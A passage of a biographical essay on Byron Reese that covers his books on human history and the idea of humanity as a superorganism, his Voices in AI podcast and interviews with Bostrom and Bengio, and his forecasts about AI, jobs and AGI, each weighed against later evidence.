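Reese wrote *Wasted* (Currency, 2021) with the literary agent Scott Hoffman. It is about how people waste time, money and natural resources, and it has less to do with AI than any of his other books.

He returned to human history in *Stories, Dice, and Rocks that Think*, which BenBella Books published in August 2022. He argues that people differ from other animals because they can recall the past and imagine the future, while all other animals live only in the present. This overstates the difference, since scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and how long ago. But no other animal plans on a scale close to ours, and Reese explains how people came to do so in three steps.

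The "stories" of the title stand for language, which let people describe events that were not happening in front of them and compare possible futures. The "dice" stand for probability theory, which let people calculate how likely an outcome was instead of only calling it probable. French mathematicians developed the theory in the 17th century, partly to answer gamblers' questions. Suppose two equally matched players agree that the first to win three games takes the pot, but they have to stop when one leads by two games to one. The leader has a one-in-two chance of winning the next game and the pot. If the leader loses it, the score is level, and the leader still has an even chance in the game after that. The leader's overall chance of winning is therefore three in four, so the leader should get three quarters of the money.

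The Innovation Show's *Are Humans Part of a Superorganism?* summarizes Reese's reasoning that people evolved to think in stories, not logic, so they "taught rocks how to think" instead. The "rocks" are computer chips, which are made from silicon. AI fits easily into this account, and in 2020 Reese had already described most AI of the time as software that studies data about the past to make projections about the future.

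Language and thinking machines appear in both this history and the one in *The Fourth Age*, but the steps between them differ. In 2018, Reese wrote that little had changed in 5,000 years and did not count probability theory as a turning point. This history adds it and leaves out agriculture and the wheel. Both lists can be reasonable, because one is about how people live and the other is about how well they predict, but the difference suggests that Reese chooses his turning points to suit the book he is writing.

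Irish Tech News' reviewer of *Stories, Dice & Rocks That Think* called Reese a good storyteller but found much of the first 150 pages read like after-dinner anecdotes and took too long to reach a point. Midwest Book Review was kinder, and said Reese "gets to the heart of what makes humans different".

### We Are Agora

*Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think* (2022) also introduced Agora, Reese's name for humanity as a superorganism, according to the book's synopsis. A superorganism is a group of living things, such as a beehive, that behaves like a single organism. Reese had used bees, ants and cells in *The Fourth Age* to explain what an emergent mind might be, but he presented the idea as one of several options for the reader. In *We Are Agora*, which BenBella published in December 2023, he argues for the idea himself, on a much larger scale.

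Reese, a beekeeper, started from the hive. As he explained in This Anthro Life's *Investigating Superorganisms and The Collective Intelligence of Humans* (2024), a bee lives for a few weeks and cannot keep its own temperature steady. A hive can, and it also has a memory, reproduces and may last a century. He considers the hive an animal in its own right, which people would recognize more easily if it had a skin. A human body works the same way, with cells that do their separate jobs without knowing that the person exists.

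He then applies the idea to people. By his figures, about 10,000 tons of food reach Manhattan every day and supply 40,000 restaurants and grocery stores in roughly the right amounts, although nobody is in charge of the total. No single person could make a pencil from raw materials, let alone a smartphone, yet factories turn out both. Reese means it literally when he says that Agora makes them.

In Reese's account, AI mainly stores and shares what Agora knows. He said life first stored information in DNA, which can take hundreds of thousands of years to change. Brains let animals learn within a lifetime, and speech let people pass on what they had learned. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now bring much of that knowledge together in one place. Reese agreed with the interviewer, Adam Gamwell, that people make up Agora while their cities and computers only help it organize.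 They also discussed internet-connected sensors that record daily life and help people make decisions, an idea very close to the Digital Echo of 2013. Reese has kept the idea of a shared human memory for a decade, but he now describes it as the memory of a living creature.

Reese told Gamwell that he had tested the theory by making predictions that evidence could prove wrong. If humanity is a superorganism, people should be unable to survive alone, and society should punish people who depart from standard practice. He thinks both are true, since most people would die on a desert island and a surgeon who ignores medical training can go to jail. By the end he was completely convinced, although he conceded that nobody can be sure Agora exists.

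Both predictions would also come true if Agora did not exist. People specialize because trade makes them better off, and surgeons have to follow rules because patients could die. The pencil example comes from a 1958 essay by Leonard Read, who used it to show that markets can coordinate strangers without anyone directing them. To support Reese's theory, a prediction would have to be correct about something these ordinary explanations can't account for.

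Humanity also lacks one of the features Reese lists for the hive, which is reproduction. Hives produce new hives, and the more successful ones leave more descendants, so evolution can shape the hive as a whole. With only one humanity, there is no such selection. People, unlike liver cells, can also change jobs. The comparison with bees shows that a group can do things none of its members can, but a group can do such things without being alive.

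The publisher's description goes further and suggests that the superorganism may be conscious and have its own goals. According to Reese in *The Fourth Age*, nobody has a test that could detect consciousness in a tree or a computer, and Agora would be harder still. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, interviewed Reese about the theory, and Skeptic's *Does Humanity Function as a Single Superorganism?* lists some of the book's eight big questions, including how Agora manifests itself. Gamwell called the argument convincing. Startupbusiness' *We Are Agora, Byron Reese explores the micro and macro of life* also covers the book, and its writer had earlier written the preface to the Italian edition of *The Fourth Age*.

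*We Are Agora* appears to be Reese's most recent book. The Goodreads page for *Infinite Progress* lists six titles by him. Five are described here, and it is unclear what the sixth is.

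## The podcast, talks and articles: how AI became the subject

Reese told the Virginia Economic Review, in an interview that appears to date from 2021, that he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area after university with no technical background. He said that he "got into artificial intelligence and had some success with that" there, and that invitations to speak followed, but he gave no dates. The success was most likely the topic-choosing software at Demand Media, since that made him known. His talks from those years suggest that he came to AI gradually, through an interest in what computers could learn from data about people.

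### From cheap websites to personal data

In the spring of 2007, Reese told an audience at the South by Southwest festival in Austin how to start an internet business for $100, and advised them not to be "a true believer in anything". According to the profile that Low reposted, he said the internet had six billion pages but still lacked most of what people were searching for. The cheapest way to add it was to use books whose copyright had expired, which then included anything published in the United States before 1923. Reese was turning vanloads of them into websites. An old Creole cookbook could become a recipe site with Google ads for shrimp and cooking pots. He advised scanning a thousand books because one such site would earn very little.

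By March 2010, Reese was talking about machines that make decisions. He was at the We Media conference in Miami to accept a "game changer" award for Demand Media, which planned to produce a page or video on anything people might want to know. The company code-named the plan Little Brother, after George Orwell, and Reese described the problem as how to "editorially program the planet". He showed an image from *The Terminator* and raised the objection that machines would start deciding things, people would become ignorant, and the machines would take over. He called this "a frightening notion of the future" in which "we lose our fundamental humanity", but said he did not think it would happen.

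This fear was easy to dismiss, and most of Demand Media's critics objected instead to low fees and poor articles. But the company's software did choose which subjects to cover, and people then produced the articles.

Reese moved from search data to personal data in his keynote at the 2011 Wolfram Data Summit. Alberto Conti, an astrophysicist who heard it, wrote in a testimonial for the Harry Walker Agency, which represents Reese, that the talk was about how "our self-generated data" will shape the future. A listener at the Crowd Conference remembered him saying that every heartbeat becomes a data point. Agencies publish only praise, but both comments also describe his subject, which was clearly the Digital Echo, two years before it appeared in *Infinite Progress*. A publicity sheet from speakers.co.uk also lists a TEDxAustin talk, without a date or subject.

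The same idea appears in Reese's later writing about AI. In *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, an article for Entrepreneur magazine from about 2018, he wrote that AI mattered because it was the start of "a planet-wide collective memory". AI seems to have given him a way to build something he had described to audiences for years.

### Voices in AI

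Gigaom launched Reese's podcast, *Voices in AI*, on October 2, 2017, about six months before *The Fourth Age* came out. It released seven episodes that day, and Reese had already recorded fifty, according to Gigaom's *New Artificial Intelligence Podcast "Voices in AI" Now Available* (2017). Five of the first guests were prominent in AI or in the debate about it:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal
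- Jeff Dean, who led Google's main AI research group
- Daphne Koller, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the online course company Coursera
- Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI
- Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*

The other two, Mark Rolston and Jared Ficklin, worked for argodesign, the design firm that was Gigaom's partner for the launch.

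In each episode, Reese talked with one guest. Gigaom's *About Voices in AI Podcast* advertised hour-long episodes with opinions ranging from "beaming techno-optimism to dark dystopian despair". Episodes later got shorter, and only two of the 27 that Metacast's *Voices in AI* lists from June 2019 onwards lasted an hour. One of those was the hundredth, with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. Reese also made *The AI Minute*, a daily one-minute summary of AI news on YouTube, and interviewed guests such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng at Gigaom's events.

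Later guests included the economist Robin Hanson, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of deep learning, and Jakob Uszkoreit, who had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Many others were executives at technology companies. Gigaom published and sponsored the show. The clients it named in 2020 included IBM and Microsoft, whose employees appeared on the podcast. There is no sign that guests paid to appear, but a friendly interview was also a good way for an analyst firm to meet potential clients.

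The podcast had reached at least episode 118 by January 12, 2021. Metacast lists no episodes between the end of April and December 2020, the period in which Ben Book took over as Gigaom's chief executive.

### What Reese asked Bostrom and Bengio

Reese was skeptical from the start of his interview with Bostrom for Gigaom's *Voices in AI* (2017), which a blog republished. Bostrom expected human-level AI and then superintelligence, meaning machines far smarter than people. Reese objected that his smartphone showed no sign of being "on a path to sapience", and that nobody understood the only human-level intelligence known to exist. Bostrom replied that the brain proves such intelligence is possible, because it is a finite biological system weighing about three pounds. He said engineers could copy its design or, perhaps sooner, find one of their own.

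Reese asked Bostrom where consciousness comes from. "The brain," Bostrom said. When Reese pressed him for the mechanism, Bostrom guessed that the right kind of computation would produce consciousness in silicon as well as in cells. But he preferred to keep this question separate from that of intelligence, since a machine that felt nothing could still have enormous effects on the world.

Reese then brought up the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of books. People slide questions in Chinese under the door, and he looks up each character in turn until a book tells him what to write. His answers are perfect, although he doesn't know what they are about. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for handling symbols, cannot understand anything. Bostrom answered that any understanding would belong to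 the whole system, the man together with the books. Reese knew the usual response, that the man could memorize every book and go for a walk and still not understand a word.

Bostrom's second answer was better. A list of every possible question and its answer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, so nobody could memorize it. A system that answers well has to compress the list by finding patterns, and that may be part of what understanding is. For example, a table of the products of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 100 billion billion entries, but a child who has learned long multiplication can work out any of them from a page of rules.

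This defeats the version of the room Reese described, but it is weaker against Searle's original, in which the man follows a rulebook. A rulebook can include the patterns, and Searle would say that the man still doesn't understand Chinese.

Reese asked whether Bostrom was most worried about deliberate misuse of AI, accidental misuse or an AI with goals of its own. Bostrom said people would have to solve the last problem first. A programmer can easily score a chess game, with one point for a win and none for a loss, but nobody can define happiness or justice in code. Reese then asked whether catastrophe was likely, or unlikely but worth worrying about because the stakes were high. "Somewhere in between," Bostrom said. He thought some people should work on the problem as insurance, whatever the exact odds.

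The two men differed most about work. When Reese asked about jobs, Bostrom replied, "The goal is full unemployment." Bostrom expected AI to create enough wealth to support everyone, provided governments shared it out, and thought people would then have to learn to find meaning in leisure, as British aristocrats once did. Reese did not pursue the disagreement and went on to his closing question.

In the first episode, Reese asked Bengio why chatbots failed his question about the nickel and the sun. Bengio blamed a lack of common sense, which children pick up by observing the world. A two-year-old knows that a dropped ball will fall, though no one has taught her physics. Most successful AI in 2017 learned from examples that people had labeled with the right answer. Bengio thought common sense would require better unsupervised learning, in which a computer learns without being told what to do,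 but said researchers did not yet know how to achieve it.

That was a good diagnosis. Large language models now handle such questions, and most of their knowledge comes from predicting the next word in huge amounts of ordinary text, without anyone labeling the answers.

Bengio said that people would "certainly" build AGI but told Reese he shouldn't ask when. He compared researchers to climbers who can't see whether there is a higher mountain behind the one they are climbing. He said existing methods might be enough to get there in ten years, or an unexpected obstacle might delay it for a hundred. Reese told both guests that he had heard estimates from five to 500 years, and he soon chose his own estimate within that range.

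### The speaking business

Reese charges $20,000 to $30,000 for a talk, in person or online, according to the booking agency Executive Speakers. The Harry Walker Agency offers eight talks, three of them about AI and employment. The others cover innovation, education, *The Fourth Age*, the next seven years and a coming "golden age" in which technology ends poverty, disease and war. Testimonials come from Google, Johnson & Johnson and JP Morgan, and from nearly 400 faculty at Texas Woman's University and 200 representatives of municipal utilities. SI Review, a trade magazine for the staffing industry, interviewed him before his keynote to staffing executives in Austin.

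He told these audiences that they had little to fear. In his publicity for the talks, he says AI and robots will create so many jobs that "our bigger problem will be a labor shortage". He compares workers worried about AI with people who once worried about electricity. When 90 percent of people farmed, he says, the other 10 percent probably thought farmers could do nothing else, but the farmers were only doing the work that society needed at the time. This is a fair point about how easily people underestimate each other. However, he also promises that the education talk will teach audiences "how to spot a robot-proof job", which suggests that robots do threaten some jobs.

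### More jobs than people

Reese also published his views in magazines, and the World Economic Forum lists him as a contributor to the LSE Business Review. He made his fullest argument about work in *Artificial Intelligence Will Be the Greatest Jobs Engine*, another Entrepreneur article from about 2018, where he wrote that AI "will be the greatest job engine the world has ever seen". He based this mainly on history, writing that technology had advanced for 250 years while unemployment in the United States almost always stayed between 5 and 10 percent.

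He gave the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. In general, when technology makes something cheaper, people either buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and both create work. Reese expected the same for translators, because companies that can translate simple documents for almost nothing will do more business abroad and need people to translate the difficult ones.

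Reese's cash machine example is less convincing now, because American banks have since closed many branches and cut teller jobs as customers moved to online banking. One technology can increase demand for a job for decades before another reduces it. Reese also cited an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could raise employment worldwide by 10 percent by 2020. The pandemic cut employment that year, so the 2020 figures are not a fair test of the estimate.

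Reese answered the worry that new jobs would require too much skill by saying that "the whole workforce just shifts up a notch". In an example he gave the Virginia Economic Review, a college professor becomes a geneticist, a high school biology teacher takes the professor's job, and a substitute teacher gets the full-time post at the high school, so nobody has to make a large jump. He estimated that about half of all jobs disappear every 50 years without causing mass unemployment.

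That works out to about 1.4 percent of jobs a year, which people can absorb through retirement and ordinary job changes. If AI removed half of all jobs in ten years, the rate would be nearly 7 percent. Reese's argument therefore depends heavily on how fast AI spreads, and he expected technological progress to keep accelerating.

In the same interview, he said that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known claim that 47 percent of jobs were at risk really referred to 47 percent of the things people do at work. He was right that they had not predicted the jobs would vanish, but wrong that the figure measured tasks. Their 2013 paper classified whole occupations and found that 47 percent of American workers were in those at high risk of automation.

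He made two concessions that his publicity leaves out. He said a supermarket cashier who serves twice as many customers with new software will not get double the pay, because "whoever owns the technology generally gets to pocket the increases". He also accepted that changes to familiar work disorient people, even if they find other work. He still predicted "an ever-increasing shortage of people", and said it would take about 30 years to put existing AI to full use even if all development stopped the next day.

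Studies from 2026 give this forecast limited support. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects. The economist Benjamin Jones, in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026), doubts that AI will ever take over every job. Reese has so far been right that AI would not cause mass unemployment, but that is a much weaker claim than predicting a shortage of workers.

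The Stanford result also challenges his idea that everyone moves up a notch. He assumed that technology destroys jobs at the bottom, such as taking orders in a fast-food restaurant, and creates them at the top. But if AI does the work of junior programmers, it removes the jobs from which people advance to senior ones.

### A century or more

Reese's confidence about jobs also depended partly on his forecast that AGI was far away. If people spend the money they save on new goods and services, that creates jobs only while people can provide them better or more cheaply than machines. With a true AGI, machines could do the new work too, which is why Bostrom expected full unemployment.

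In the 2018 article about Musk, Reese put himself at the high end of the range from five to 500 years and wrote that the kind of AI people see in movies was "a century or more away". Musk had written in 2014, in a comment he soon deleted, that AI could cause something "seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. Reese's reasons included gaps in knowledge about brains and minds, which he described again in his 2020 interview. He added that consciousness might be necessary for human intelligence.

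He also pointed to the AI of the day, such as an airline's computer that could hardly tell an "A" from an "H" or an "8" when he read it his frequent flier number. He found it "farfetched" that a technique as simple as making projections from past data could produce something as versatile as a person. Reese thought others expected AGI soon because films had made it seem real and because people in the technology industry believed that humans are machines.

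His argument about simple techniques was reasonable in 2018 but has turned out to be his weakest. Large language models start from almost exactly the technique he described, since they learn to predict text from existing text. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Reese defined AGI as an AI "as smart and creative as you and me". Current systems still fall short of that in some ways. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

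Most researchers already expected AGI much sooner than Reese did when he made his forecast. Bostrom had told him in 2017 that the median answer in surveys of leading experts was 2040 or 2050. In a larger survey from 2023, the median machine learning researcher gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2047, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. That date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, and about 70 years earlier than the soonest date Reese had considered likely. A hundred years now looks far too long, although nobody can rule out the obstacle Bengio warned about.

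### Since the arrival of chatbots

Reese has since written *The 4 Billion-Year History of AI's Large Language Models* with Brett Hurt, another Austin entrepreneur. Podcast.show (2023) lists it among the resources for an interview Reese gave that December. The title fits the way he described the models while promoting *We Are Agora*, as the latest form of memory. That description leaves open what happens when the models begin to act on the information they hold.

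He remained optimistic about AI's risks. On *The Emergent Future*, a podcast from The Futurists about *We Are Agora*, he discussed superintelligence and the conflict between "AI Doomers", who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and "Accelerationists", who want to develop it faster. According to the hosts, his message is that humanity is "going to be all right". It is unclear what he thinks governments should do about AI, or whether he still believes AGI is a century away.

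The Harry Walker Agency, founded in 1946, still offers Reese's talk on the labor shortage, on a page that celebrates the agency's 80th year. But the page also calls *The Fourth Age* an "upcoming" book, so the agency probably wrote the description before April 2018 and never updated it.
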